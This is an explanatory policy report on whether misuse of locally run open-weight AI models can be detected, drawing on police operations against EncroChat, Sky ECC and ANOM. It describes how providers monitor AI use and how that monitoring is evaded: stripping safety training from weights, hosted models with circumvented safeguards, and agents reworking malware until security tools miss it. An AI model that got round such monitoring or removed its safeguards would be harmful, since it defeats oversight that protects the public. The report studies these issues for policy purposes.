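# Detecting misuse of locally run open-weight AI models: what police infiltration of encrypted phone networks can and cannot teach

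## What a provider sees, and what it cannot see when a model runs locally

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers (typically billions of them) that the model learned during training. Anyone who has the weights file and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead keep the weights of their most capable models private, and users reach those models only by sending requests to computers the companies control. This allows the companies to watch for criminal use. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no company is in a position to monitor its use or answer police questions about it.

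### Open weights and the three ways of using them

Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference, and it takes far less computing than training. People often call models with public weights "open source". In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" for most of them, because the developers keep back the training data and process. They also stress that a company cannot take weights back once it has published them.

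In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Governments face the same limit. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model, but a similar order about an open-weight model would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

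People use open-weight models in three ways. Some pay an inference provider, a company that runs the models on its own or rented machines and sells access to them. Others rent processors from a cloud company and install a model there themselves. The rest run a model on a machine they own. That machine can be a laptop if the model is small, but *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the London defence and security institute RUSI, puts the hardware for one of the largest models at £220,000 or more.

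A hosted model runs on a company's servers, which handle every request and answer, whether the model's weights are secret or public. A local model is an open-weight model running on hardware its user controls, with no provider handling the requests. Rented processors fall between the two, since the user controls the software but someone else owns the machine. People have ordinary reasons for wanting a local model. A hospital may not be allowed to send patient records elsewhere, and some places have no reliable internet connection.

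### What provider monitoring consists of

In provider monitoring, the company that runs a model checks requests, answers and accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes in some detail how one company does this. Software scans what users write and how they behave, using classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), other AI models, blocklists, and matching against known material. It looks for patterns across a long conversation, or across several, because a message that seems harmless alone may be harmful when read with others. When the software flags something, trained staff read it in context and decide whether the user has broken the rules. If so, OpenAI closes the account, closes the person's other accounts and tries to stop them opening new ones. Staff refer a small number of cases for deeper investigation, and notify the police when they see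 an imminent and credible risk to other people.

Providers also give the police information on request. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy*, in force since January 2026, the company releases user data to governments only on valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2025 lists only 75 requests for the content of users' activity, of which 62 led to disclosure, covering 84 accounts. OpenAI also received 224 requests for other account records and released data for 146 of them. It received ten emergency requests and released data for one. Police who make a legal request usually have someone in mind already, whereas monitoring can turn up a suspect nobody was looking for.

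With an open-weight model, what survives of all this depends on where the model runs.

| | Inference provider | Rented processors | User's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | Pass through the provider's servers, where the provider can check and keep them | Stay inside the rented machine, which its owner does not ordinarily read | Need never leave the machine |
| Account and payment data | The provider holds them | The rental company holds them | None, beyond a possible trace of the download or of the hardware purchase |
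| Trained-in refusals | Present unless someone has altered the weights | Present unless someone has altered the weights | Present unless someone has altered the weights |
| Separate filters on requests and answers | Only if the provider runs them | Only if the user installs them | Only if the user installs them |
| Suspension | The provider can close the account | The rental company can end the rental | Nobody can do it |
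| Report to the police | Possible, with the text of the conversations | Possible, but with little more than billing and usage records | No company holds anything to report |

The table omits the model's developer because, unless it also sells access, it sees nothing in any of the three cases. Tse and colleagues list this "loss of visibility" among the risks of release because developers cannot observe deployments, spot patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. The trained-in refusals listed in the table give little protection, since users can remove the safety training from open weights. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models altered in this way are already in circulation. An inference provider could run separate filters on everything, but RUSI reviewed the documentation of five prominent providers and found none that described doing so.

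Even a hosted service sees less than the table might suggest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. During that time, the account details pointed to that company, itself a victim. Cybersecurity Dive, covering a Google study of September 2026, described an attacker who used a switching tool to move between Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. Each company presumably saw only its own share of the work.

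### The published record of criminal use

Several providers now publish what they find about misuse. The most systematic account is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, producing 13,873 observations. About two-thirds of the accounts (560) involved malware development. The share of users they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

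A provider can sometimes see misuse of its service in detail. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a group, which it links to Russian state espionage, whose AI agents checked whether security products were detecting its malware and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Because the group did much of its work on Anthropic's service, Anthropic could describe its methods, count more than 20 organisations among its targets and give one operator's online handle.

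OpenAI has also reported fraud and propaganda. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, OpenAI banned the accounts of a network in Poipet, Cambodia, that had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and impersonating the police, and blocked it from registering again. In October 2026 the company followed this with *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covers one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign.

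According to RUSI, most documented criminal activity has so far used closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights and serve the model themselves. Some apparent exceptions also relied on a server. PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russia-linked hacking group APT28 used to collect files from victims' computers, got its commands from open models, but it reached them through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, so its requests went to someone else's machine (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In February 2026, Google found that Xanthorox, which was sold to criminals as an independent model, relied on commercial hosted models with their safeguards circumvented.

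### Why the record says little about local use

This evidence covers only misuse that passed through a provider's servers, where the provider could detect it. Nobody has an equivalent view of models run locally, so a crime planned with one is recorded only if something else exposes it, such as a seized computer or a boast in a chat room.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 criminals use hosted models and 1,000 use local ones. If providers catch 30% of the hosted users and 0.5% of the local users are discovered by chance, the published record will contain 300 hosted cases and five local ones. Someone reading it would conclude that criminals overwhelmingly prefer hosted models, although equal numbers use each. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the published record cannot be corrected for this difference.

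Anthropic acknowledges that its published cases are also selective in other ways. The 832 accounts are a subset of those it banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify them. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise in high-risk users. In its September report, the company warns that its case studies "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked them for being notable and new.

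Little is known directly about local misuse. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, NPR's reporters could find only anecdotes. A person in a pro-ISIS chat room said they had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a cybercrime forum user who asked for help with scam calls was pointed to a tool for removing safeguards. The first claim is unverified, and the forum user may never have followed the recommendation.

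Evidence that starts from the harm and works back is less exposed to this bias, but it gives a mixed picture. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes an attack program that criminals had planned to use on a mass scale against a previously unknown software flaw. Google's researchers were highly confident that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, because the code had the over-explained, textbook style of AI output and included a made-up severity score. They did not believe the model was Gemini, but they did not identify it. Their findings fit both a competitor's hosted model and a local one.

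In one area the harm-first evidence does point to open models. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) and Casper and colleagues both state that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images. Part of the evidence Casper and colleagues cite comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for such images and has them taken down, so it begins with the material rather than with user accounts. This doesn't show that fraudsters and hackers behave the same way, because hosted image services try hard to block this material, which gives offenders a stronger reason to use open models than a scammer who wants a polite email in good English has. But it does show that criminals will use open models in large numbers when they have a reason to.

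The apparent preference for hosted models also seems partly real. Hosted models are better. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that the most capable open-weight model it tested on hacking tasks trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months. The gap is shrinking, as AISI had measured it at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Criminals also go to some trouble to keep using hosted services. Google Threat Intelligence Group described middlemen who sell anonymous access to premium models, and automated systems that open new accounts as fast as companies close them. People would be unlikely to pay for this if a local model worked as well. The evidence supports the claim that hosted models are popular with criminals, but any estimate of how much misuse happens locally would be little more than a guess.

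### The comparison with encrypted phones

Police have lost similar access before. For decades, an officer with a warrant could get the content of a conversation from the phone company that carried it. End-to-end encryption ended that for many messages, because only the communicating devices hold the keys. Services that use it, such as WhatsApp and Signal, cannot read the messages they carry, so they cannot give police the content.

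Some criminals used encrypted phone networks such as EncroChat, Sky ECC and ANOM, which were closed messaging services sold together with modified phones. Between 2018 and 2024, police forces hacked, seized or secretly ran several such networks and read messages whose senders believed them safe. In each case, investigators needed an access point, a place in the system where they could obtain readable data: a server, the channel that delivered software updates, the operator of the business, or the phone itself.

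With encrypted phones, as with local AI models, investigators have no company that a court can order to produce the text. But a phone message has to reach another person over a network that somebody operates, while a request to a local model need not leave the user's computer. Whether the police operations against encrypted phones are any guide to detecting local misuse depends on how much they relied on the operator and the network.

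## How police got into EncroChat and Sky ECC

EncroChat's messages were encrypted before they left the phones, so French investigators used the company's servers to plant software on the phones. About a year later, Belgian, Dutch and French police got into Sky ECC by a different method that also started with the servers.

### The EncroChat phone and the company behind it

EncroChat sold the phones and ran the service that connected them. *A Real-World Law-Enforcement Hack* (Albrecht, Park and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed public reconstruction of the case, calls this arrangement vertically integrated. The company altered ordinary Android smartphones, installed its own apps and issued the digital certificates that its phones and servers used to identify one another.

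*The Case of Encrochat* (Albrecht, Park and colleagues, 2024), a set of conference slides on the same research, lists the changes the company made to its phones. It disconnected the GPS receiver, the camera and the USB port, and disabled the tools that technicians use to examine an Android phone. Each phone could start up in either of two operating systems, one that looked like normal Android and one that held EncroChat's apps for messages, calls and notes. Users went by pseudonyms and could write only to other EncroChat users. Messages deleted themselves after seven days by default. Users could also wipe the phone by entering a particular PIN, according to the news site Vice.

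British prosecutors argued in 2021 that only criminals used EncroChat. They pointed to the price, which they put at £2,400 to £3,000 a year, to the secretive way a few outlets sold the devices, and to the absence of complaints from legitimate customers after the network collapsed. The company had told Vice that it was a legitimate business with clients in 140 countries. Albrecht and colleagues could not determine the amount of collateral damage.

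EncroChat built its message encryption on the Signal protocol, the published method behind Signal and WhatsApp, so the encryption was not an obvious weak point. But every message went through the company's servers, which were virtual machines (computers simulated in software) rented from the cloud company OVH in Roubaix, in northern France. Someone with access to the host's equipment can copy a virtual machine much like a file, without approaching the customer.

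### Copying the servers

In December 2018 a French court allowed police to copy EncroChat's virtual machines, which they did in January and October 2019. EncroChat had encrypted most of the disks, but not those of some machines, including servers running Tang, a program that gives other computers on a network what they need to unlock their own disks. With technical help from Europol, the EU's police agency, investigators recovered the password to a related machine, "theskeletonkey". When Albrecht and colleagues tried a standard guessing program with a public list of leaked passwords, it found this one in a hundredth of a second.

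The unlocked machines held EncroChat's customer management system, which contained login records, real internet addresses, payment data, the phones' identification numbers, and resellers' pseudonyms alongside delivery addresses. Police knew a good deal about the business and its sales network before they had read any chats.

They also found backups of notes that customers had written on their phones. EncroChat had protected the key to each customer's notes with a password of at least 15 characters. Investigators tried to crack 7,582 of these keys and succeeded with 981, or about one in eight. This opened 8,725 files, many of them about the drug trade. They failed with the other keys, which suggests that the long passwords customers chose were often harder to crack than the one EncroChat had chosen for a critical server.

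Police still could not read the messages, because the keys were on the phones. According to a document obtained by Vice, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) worked for more than 18 months with the Gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces, to find a vulnerability that would give them access to the content.

### From the servers to the phones

On 30 January 2020 a French court authorised police to install a "computer data capture device" on the OVH server. On 12 February it extended the authorisation to the phones connected to that server. French law had allowed this kind of hacking, with a judge's approval, since 2011, according to *EncroChat*, a legal history of the case in the European criminal-law journal eucrim.

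The investigators then needed to control how the phones got their software. During March, the court told OVH and the companies that handled EncroChat's domain names not to interfere with the operation. It ordered Gandi, one of the domain name companies, to redirect all traffic for EncroChat's main domain, encrochat.ch. It also ordered OVH to divert traffic to police equipment, on condition that this affected only EncroChat's software updates.

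The attack took place on 1 April 2020. At 12:01 the domain's DNS entry switched to Gandi. At 17:15 the investigators put their malware on EncroChat's update servers, and at 23:01 the DNS entry switched back. Albrecht and colleagues worked out this sequence from eight French warrants, court cases in Britain and Germany, press reports and historical domain records. They could not explain the two switches.

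It is unclear how the phones came to accept the malware. Android updates an app only if the new version is signed with the same private key as the old one. So the investigators either had EncroChat's signing key or found a way around the check, and Albrecht and colleagues still listed this as an open question in 2024. The French state has kept its methods secret on grounds of national defence.

In August 2026, the journalist Duncan Campbell published further details in a long Computer Weekly article. According to a summary in the newsletter this week in security's *august 23 2026 edition* (2026), the French used Bad Binder, an exploit for an Android flaw, and delivered the attack partly through the software update feature. The same exploit had earlier helped the Israeli company NSO Group install its Pegasus spyware. Someone had posted it publicly on GitHub a few months before the operation,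 according to Risky Bulletin's *Slovakia finds Russian backdoor in traffic speed cameras*.

Bad Binder allows a program already running on a phone to take control of the rest of it, which would explain how the implant could read other apps' data. It would not by itself get a program onto the phone, and police presumably used the update servers for that. Vice had already reported, from police documents, that the authorities pushed a malicious update from EncroChat's server to individual phones. The evidence that police used the update channel is therefore strong, but the role of the signing key remains uncertain.

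### What the implant copied

The implant first sent the French authorities the data already stored on the phone, including chat messages, notes, contacts, call logs, passwords and the phone's identification number. The stored chats probably went back only about a week for users who had kept the default setting, which deleted messages after seven days. The implant then forwarded new messages to police servers in real time.

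Each message still went from one phone to the other encrypted as EncroChat had designed, but the implant also sent police a readable copy. Neither person in the conversation would have noticed a difference on the screen.

Investigators could also make the phones report the name and unique hardware number of each nearby Wi-Fi access point, according to the document seen by Vice. EncroChat had disconnected the GPS, but anyone who knows where those access points are can estimate the phone's location.

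Accounts of the operation's reach differ. Albrecht and colleagues report at least 20,000 infected phones and 1,136 gigabytes of data. The legal history in eucrim says that police collected data from over 66,000 users, but that figure may be closer to the total number of subscribers than to the number of phones that ran the implant. Computer Weekly's *Three years on EncroChat cryptophone hack nets 6500 arrests* reports that police collected more than 115 million messages and photographs.

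The implant was unreliable. Luke Shrimpton, a senior technical officer at the NCA, and Campbell, acting as a forensic expert, said so in a joint report for a trial at the Old Bailey in London. Computer Weekly, which covered the trial, reported that the software often stopped working. A message missing from the police record may therefore still have been sent.

### How EncroChat found out

In May 2020, EncroChat users complained that they could not wipe their phones remotely. The company investigated, found malware on the devices and sent out an update to remove it, but the malware returned almost immediately. According to Risky Bulletin, however, EncroChat noticed the hack after the French deployed a second exploit that failed. Both accounts could be true if the failed exploit broke the wipe function, but that is a guess.

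The French court meanwhile renewed its permission for another four months and extended the attack to a further update address. EncroChat asked for help from KPN, the Dutch telecoms company that supplied its SIM cards, and KPN blocked connections to the servers running the attack. On 12 June EncroChat told its customers that government entities had seized its domains and that it could no longer guarantee their security. It told them to switch off their phones and dispose of them, and then it shut down.

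The notice also shows how little the company understood about the compromise. It estimated that the compromise had lasted about 30 minutes and had reached around half of one phone model's devices in Europe, when police had been collecting messages for more than ten weeks. EncroChat usually fixed security problems by sending out an update, which was no use against an attacker who was already in the update system.

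### How the messages reached other countries

French and Dutch investigators formed a joint team, and the Gendarmerie assigned more than 60 officers to a task force in France code-named "Emma 95". The team held five coordination meetings at Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors cooperate across borders, to identify linked investigations and settle possible conflicts over jurisdiction (Eurojust, 2020).

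French authorities carried out the hacking, including on phones in other countries. A German prosecutor who wanted messages from German users sent France a European Investigation Order, which one EU state uses to ask another to gather or hand over evidence. Because France already held the data, the prosecutor only had to request a copy and did not have to ask France to hack anyone.

Eurojust reported that a large Europol team analysed millions of messages in real time, checked them against other data and coordinated their transfer to the countries concerned. The NCA received data from about 6,000 phones in the UK, too much for officers to read quickly, and some of it concerned planned violence. Computer Weekly's *How the UK crime agency repurposed Amazon cloud platform to analyse EncroChat* describes how the agency adapted an existing data analysis system to pick out threats to life.

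### Sky ECC: storing first, reading later

Sky Global, a Canadian company, made Sky ECC. The network had about 70,000 active users by 2020, nearly a quarter of them around the ports of Rotterdam and Antwerp, according to Project Brazen's *How to Hack a Phone, Cocaine Style*. Its servers, like EncroChat's, were in Roubaix.

Police began intercepting and storing traffic at those servers in June 2019, although they could not yet read the messages. Even encrypted traffic can show which devices were active and when. Dutch police specialists later developed a technique to decrypt the messages.

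Dutch court records describe two parts of that work. The specialists found a way to copy the working memory of a Sky ECC server without taking it offline. The copy could contain keys and passwords, which a computer keeps in working memory while using them, even when its disk is encrypted. The specialists also developed a "man in the middle", a police system placed between the phones and the company's servers, from which investigators could obtain the keys needed to read users' messages. Police could follow conversations live from February 2021, and they announced the operation in March.

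Project Brazen compares this with EncroChat, and both operations moved from stored messages to live ones. But on EncroChat the implant found readable messages stored on the phones, whereas on Sky ECC police had stored encrypted traffic for up to 20 months without knowing whether they would ever be able to read it.

That gamble would probably have failed against EncroChat. The Signal protocol constantly changes its keys and discards the old ones, so someone who steals a key today cannot use it to read last year's messages. This is called forward secrecy. Police later read Sky ECC messages they had stored, which suggests that its design offered less of this protection. Forward secrecy may also help explain why the French targeted EncroChat's phones instead of just recording its traffic, though they have not said so.

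### Why the encryption mathematics survived

Nothing in the public record suggests that police broke either network's cipher mathematically, which would mean recovering messages from their encrypted form without the key.

Police did not need to decrypt EncroChat chats, because the implant copied messages on the phone, where the user could read them too. *EncroChat* recounts that France's highest criminal court reviewed the case file in March 2023, including parts the defence had not seen, and held that police had captured the data in readable form without decrypting it. For the passwords on EncroChat's server and notes backups, investigators were guessing what people had chosen.

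Police decrypted Sky ECC messages with keys taken from the system. The weakness was in how the service stored and exchanged its keys.

### What both operations depended on

Investigators used several access points, and they relied on them to different degrees in the two cases.

| Access point | EncroChat | Sky ECC |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Police copied it in 2019 and later used it to reach the phones | Police intercepted its traffic from June 2019 and copied its working memory |
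| Update channel | Delivered the implant from 1 April 2020 | No clear role in the public record |
| Operator | Did not cooperate, and tried to remove the malware | Did not cooperate |
| Phone | The implant copied stored and live messages | A source of keys, through the man in the middle |

No operator in the table helped the police. That access point became important with ANOM, a phone network that police ran themselves.

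Behind these access points are four features that the two networks had in common:

- **A central server.** Every phone had to connect to machines in Roubaix, so a French court could authorise police to copy those machines or intercept their traffic. The police did not have to find the users first.
- **An operator who could push software to the phones.** The phones were built to accept apps and updates from the company. EncroChat's investigators exploited this directly. In the Sky ECC case they exploited something close to it, the phones' automatic exchanges with the company's servers.
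- **A closed set of paying users.** One successful attack could reach people in many countries, because they had all bought the same product. It also helped the police legally. French authorities treated the EncroChat system itself as illegal, which allowed them to collect data without individual suspicion against each user.
- **Messages between people.** A message has to leave one phone and become readable on another, which gives an investigator traffic to intercept and two devices to attack. If police had control of one phone, they could read both sides of its conversations, however careful the other person had been. The messages were also useful evidence in themselves, since dealers wrote openly to each other about prices, customers and quantities.

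Later operations followed a similar pattern. An international police operation shut down Ghost in September 2024. Ghost had all four features, and Australian police read its messages by altering the updates its administrator regularly sent to the phones. Dutch and French police closed Matrix in December 2024 after reading its messages for three months. Matrix had central servers and a closed group of paying users who wrote to one another, but the police did not say in their announcements whether investigators had sent software to the phones.

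## ANOM, the phone network that police ran themselves

The FBI and the Australian Federal Police (AFP) altered ANOM's software before the phones went on sale, so the phones criminals bought copied their messages to the police. Police therefore did not have to get past an unwilling company, as they did to read EncroChat and Sky ECC messages.

### An informant with a phone to sell

In 2017 the FBI's San Diego office began investigating Phantom Secure, a company whose encrypted phones cost $1,500 to $2,000 for six months of service. The business closed when its chief executive, Vincent Ramos, went to jail in March 2018, and its customers needed a new supplier.

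The fullest public account of what the FBI did next is *Affidavit in Support of Application for Search Warrant* (Cheviron, 2021). In it, an FBI agent asks a judge for access to a drug suspect's Google account and explains where the evidence came from. After Ramos's arrest, agents recruited an informant who had sold phones for both Phantom Secure and Sky Global and had put a lot of money into developing a rival, called Anom. The informant, who was facing charges and hoped for a shorter sentence, offered Anom to the FBI. The FBI also paid the informant $120,000 for the work and $59,508 for travel and living costs.

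The informant's contacts mattered as much as the software, because customers would trust the phone if their distributors trusted the informant. The phones were not sold in shops. A buyer had to know a distributor, who would vet them through personal acquaintance or past criminal dealings. This vetting was meant to keep the phones away from police, but it gave no protection against a supplier who was working for them.

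In October 2018 the informant began offering ANOM to three former Phantom Secure distributors, whose criminal connections were mainly in Australia. They agreed, expecting to make a lot of money. About fifty phones went out in a trial, which the AFP monitored under a court order. The AFP reported that every trial user was using the phone for crime. Sales were slow at first but picked up by the summer of 2019, mostly through word of mouth.

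Distributors later advertised ANOM as "Built by criminals for criminals". Given the informant's previous conviction for importing drugs, that was at least partly true.

### How the copies reached the FBI

On EncroChat, police had to install an implant on phones already in use. On ANOM the copying was part of the product. According to Cheviron, it worked like this for phones outside the United States:

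1. The FBI, the AFP and the informant built a master key into the encryption system. It attached itself invisibly to each message.
2. When a user sent a message, the system also sent an encrypted copy, much like a blind copy of an email, to a server outside the United States that the investigators called an "iBot".
3. The iBot server decrypted the copy and immediately encrypted it again with a code belonging to the FBI.
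4. The copy then went to a second server, which the FBI owned, where agents could decrypt and read it.

The recipient got the original message. The copy carried additional metadata, according to Balani's Australian legal commentary *AN0M in the High Court* (2026). Each user had a fixed identifier, and the FBI kept a list matching identifiers to screen names, so it could still identify users who changed their names.

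End-to-end encryption gives no protection from whoever wrote the software on the phones, which on ANOM included the police.

The FBI had helped create the network, but for the first year it could not review the traffic because the Australian court order did not allow the AFP to share message content with foreign partners. In the summer of 2019, the FBI approached a third country, which agreed to host an iBot server, get an order from its own courts to copy that server, and give the FBI the copy under a mutual legal assistance treaty, the usual channel through which states exchange evidence.

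The third country's court gave its approval in October 2019, and the first data reached the FBI on 21 October. By the end, the country was sending the FBI a copy of the data every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Its last court order was due to expire on 7 June 2021, the day police around the world made their arrests.

### What the operation produced

By May 2021 the FBI had catalogued more than 20 million messages from 11,800 devices in over 90 countries. About 9,000 devices were active, up from about 3,000 before Sky ECC closed that March. In one case from October 2020, traffickers used ANOM to discuss a shipping container of tuna travelling from Ecuador to Belgium, and Belgian police found 613 kilograms of cocaine in it.

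*All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office in February 2025, gives final totals of more than 12,000 devices in 100 countries, 27 million messages and over 300 criminal groups. On 7 June 2021 more than 10,000 officers searched over 700 places and made over 500 arrests, and arrests have since risen to about 1,200. Police also seized more than 12 tons of cocaine, 300 firearms and $58 million in various currencies. The prosecutors credit the operation with preventing over 150 threats to life. These totals come from an agency describing its own success, and the arrests did not necessarily lead to convictions.

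Counts for Australia vary. Balani gives 921 phones, almost 1,000 arrests and 400 people charged, while iTnews' *High Court upholds retrospective legal fix for AN0M surveillance sting* reports 1,650 users and over 390 arrests. Some phones may have had more than one user. Both report that about 28 million messages reached the AFP, which is so close to the FBI's worldwide total that it probably covers the whole network, not only Australia.

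US prosecutors charged 17 people with distributing the phones, which the FBI was helping to supply. By February 2025, eight had been extradited and pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy, and the first two to be sentenced received 63 and 60 months in prison. Several admitted obstructing justice by remotely wiping phones that police had seized.

### Why the FBI did not read messages from phones in the United States

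The FBI "geo-fenced" the United States, so messages sent from phones with a US mobile country code did not reach its server. This excluded about 15 users, and the AFP agreed to watch their phones for threats to life.

Cheviron does not explain the exclusion, but the Fourth Amendment may be the reason. It restricts searches, and its protection is strongest for people inside the United States. When the foreign distributors asked a US court to suppress the ANOM evidence, the court refused because the Fourth Amendment did not apply to them. Prosecutors could not have relied on that argument if the FBI had read the messages of someone in the United States.

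Althaus and Samek (2025), two German lawyers, are harsher in *Vertrauen statt Rechtsstaat* ("Trust instead of the rule of law"). They argue that the exclusion suggests the FBI knew the operation was legally doubtful, and that Europeans got less protection than Americans. They describe it as an exemption for US citizens, which doesn't quite match the affidavit. The filter depended on the phone rather than on the user's citizenship, so an American using ANOM in Spain would have been monitored like anyone else there. Their complaint about unequal protection still has merit, because the FBI followed the limits that applied at home and relied on another country's court for everyone else.

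### The third country

The FBI did not name the third country, which had asked for secrecy. In September 2025 the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ) and other media identified it as Lithuania. LRT's *FBI-run encrypted phone data was stored on server in Lithuania* (2025) places the server in the northern city of Šiauliai. In its February 2025 announcement, the US had already listed the Lithuanian Criminal Police Bureau among the agencies involved, without describing the bureau's role.

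The more damaging reports concerned what the Lithuanian judge had been told. On 3 October 2019 the judge authorised police to copy a server that the order described as used by international criminal groups. The order did not mention that law enforcement controlled the server. According to leaked correspondence, an early FBI draft did mention this, but the detail was removed at the suggestion of Lithuanian officials.

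Althaus and Samek, relying on the FAZ's reporting, list three things missing from the request:

- The FBI had developed the messaging service itself.
- The server held messages that had already been decrypted.
- The copying was continuous surveillance, not a single backup.

The Lithuanian police had rented the server on the FBI's behalf. If the reports are right, the judge let the police copy the server without knowing that they had rented it themselves. Remigijus Merkevičius, a Lithuanian professor of criminal law, told the FAZ that the judge would not have signed if she had known the facts. The FBI maintains that the operation was lawful. Lithuania's prosecutors have declined to comment, citing confidentiality commitments. Althaus and Samek treat the reports as still needing confirmation in court.

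### Had the police helped the crimes along?

Defendants in Finland argued that the FBI had taken part in drug offences by building and supplying the app. In *KKO:2023:14* (2023), the Supreme Court of Finland distinguished supplying a means of communication from inciting a crime. Under European human rights law, a trial is unfair if it relies on evidence obtained through incitement, meaning that the authorities led someone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed.

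The court accepted that the app could have made it easier to plan offences. But the FBI had not contacted the defendants or offered to buy drugs from them. The defendants already knew each other, because users needed a person's username to message them, and they could have chosen another service. The court compared ANOM to any other messaging platform, whose operator does not become an accomplice by carrying a drug dealer's messages.

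This reasoning seems sound for a messaging service, but only if the police added nothing to what the users said to each other.

### How the courts ruled

Finland's Supreme Court also ruled on the interception and found it unlawful, since people in Finland had written confidential messages to other people in Finland and nobody had obtained a Finnish warrant. The court admitted the messages anyway, because Finnish law excludes unlawfully obtained evidence only when using it would make the trial unfair. The defendants had lawyers and had seen the same material as the prosecutor, and there was no sign that anyone had altered the messages. In 2021, a lower Finnish court had refused to admit ANOM messages against two suspects, according to Vice's *Court Throws Out Messages Obtained by FBI Honeypot Phone Company Anom*.

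Germany's highest criminal court, the BGH (2025), ruled on 9 January that ANOM messages were admissible. It presumed that foreign authorities had acted lawfully unless there were reliable signs that they had not, and it did not count secrecy about the third country as such a sign. It also rejected the argument that the operation was mass surveillance without suspicion. According to the detectives' association BDK, which quotes the court's press release, the judges reasoned that buying an ANOM phone was itself grounds for suspicion, because the phones were expensive and sold only in criminal circles.

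Wahl (2026), in *What Remains of the ordre public in Transnational Surveillance*, argues that this places suspicion on an object, when German law requires suspicion of a particular person. By the same logic, Wahl writes, anyone with a numbered account in the Cayman Islands would be a suspected money launderer. Wahl also argues that the rules on mutual legal assistance assume that one country asks another for a specific measure. German federal police gained access to the decrypted messages in September 2020, but German prosecutors made their formal request only in April 2021. The US Justice Department agreed to the use of the data but said the FBI would not testify or authenticate documents.

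Some German courts had been more sceptical. Althaus and Samek cite the regional court in Darmstadt, which considered that it could not check whether the surveillance met basic legal standards without seeing the foreign court's orders. The journal HRRS reproduces a ruling in another case, where a regional court had held that ANOM chats could not be used as evidence. The challenge to that finding failed on a procedural point, without a decision on whether it was right.

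A convicted user then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which declined to take up the complaint in a decision dated 23 September 2025 (*2 BvR 625/25*). It held that trust in the other state stands until facts undermine it. The FAZ published its report about the Lithuanian judge six days later, and the court published its decision two days after that. It is hard to say whether the court would have ruled differently had it seen the report, since it also considered the details of the foreign procedure largely irrelevant. But Althaus and Samek make a strong point about the burden on defendants, who can overturn the presumption of trust only with facts about an operation that the authorities are keeping secret.

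In Australia, the AFP had warrants under surveillance-device and criminal-investigation laws, but a separate statute governs the interception of messages passing over a telecommunications system. The questions before the High Court of Australia in *CD & Anor v. Director of Public Prosecutions (SA) & Anor* included whether a message starts passing over that system when the user presses "send", which would make the secret copying an interception, and whether the iBot server could count as an intended recipient. Two courts in South Australia had already sided with the prosecution.

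The High Court agreed on 7 November 2024 to hear the appeal. Two weeks later the government introduced a bill, and by 10 December it was law as the Parliament of Australia's *Surveillance Legislation (Confirmation of Application) Act 2024* (2024). The Act treats information obtained under the ANOM warrants as lawfully obtained and never intercepted, even in trials that had already begun. The two defendants argued that Parliament had taken over the courts' role. In the High Court of Australia's *CD & Anor v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2025), the judges unanimously upheld the Act. The majority treated it as a rule about evidence that leaves courts to decide guilt. The High Court then withdrew its permission for the original appeal, so it never decided whether the AFP had intercepted the messages. Balani points out that the messages are so incriminating that admitting them may largely decide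 the verdict.

Estonia's Supreme Court also allowed the messages as evidence (Riigikohus, *nn ANOM-i tõendeid saab Eestis tõendina kasutada*, 2025). The first ANOM case before the European Court of Human Rights, *Raal & Reudolph v Estonia*, appears to be still pending. The campaign group Fair Trials and the European Criminal Bar Association have intervened to argue that a court using such evidence must be able to check how the foreign operation worked, and that defendants need access to the underlying data. A judgment accepting these arguments would matter most in countries that, like Germany, have relied on trust between states.

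### An AI service or model supplied by police

Police could try the same thing with AI by secretly running a hosted service or by publishing an open-weight model under a false name.

Evidence would be easier to collect from a hosted service than it was from ANOM, because the operator of a hosted model ordinarily receives every request in readable form, whereas the FBI needed a master key to read ANOM's messages. Some criminals would probably sign up. Buyers of Xanthorox, the supposedly independent criminal model, already trusted a server they knew little about, and the cost of hardware for the largest open-weight models gives people a reason to pay someone else to run them.

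The service might still struggle to grow as ANOM did. ANOM phones could only reach each other, so every buyer had a reason to get their partners to buy one too. Chatbot users don't need their partners to use the same chatbot, and a customer who becomes suspicious can switch to another without losing any contacts.

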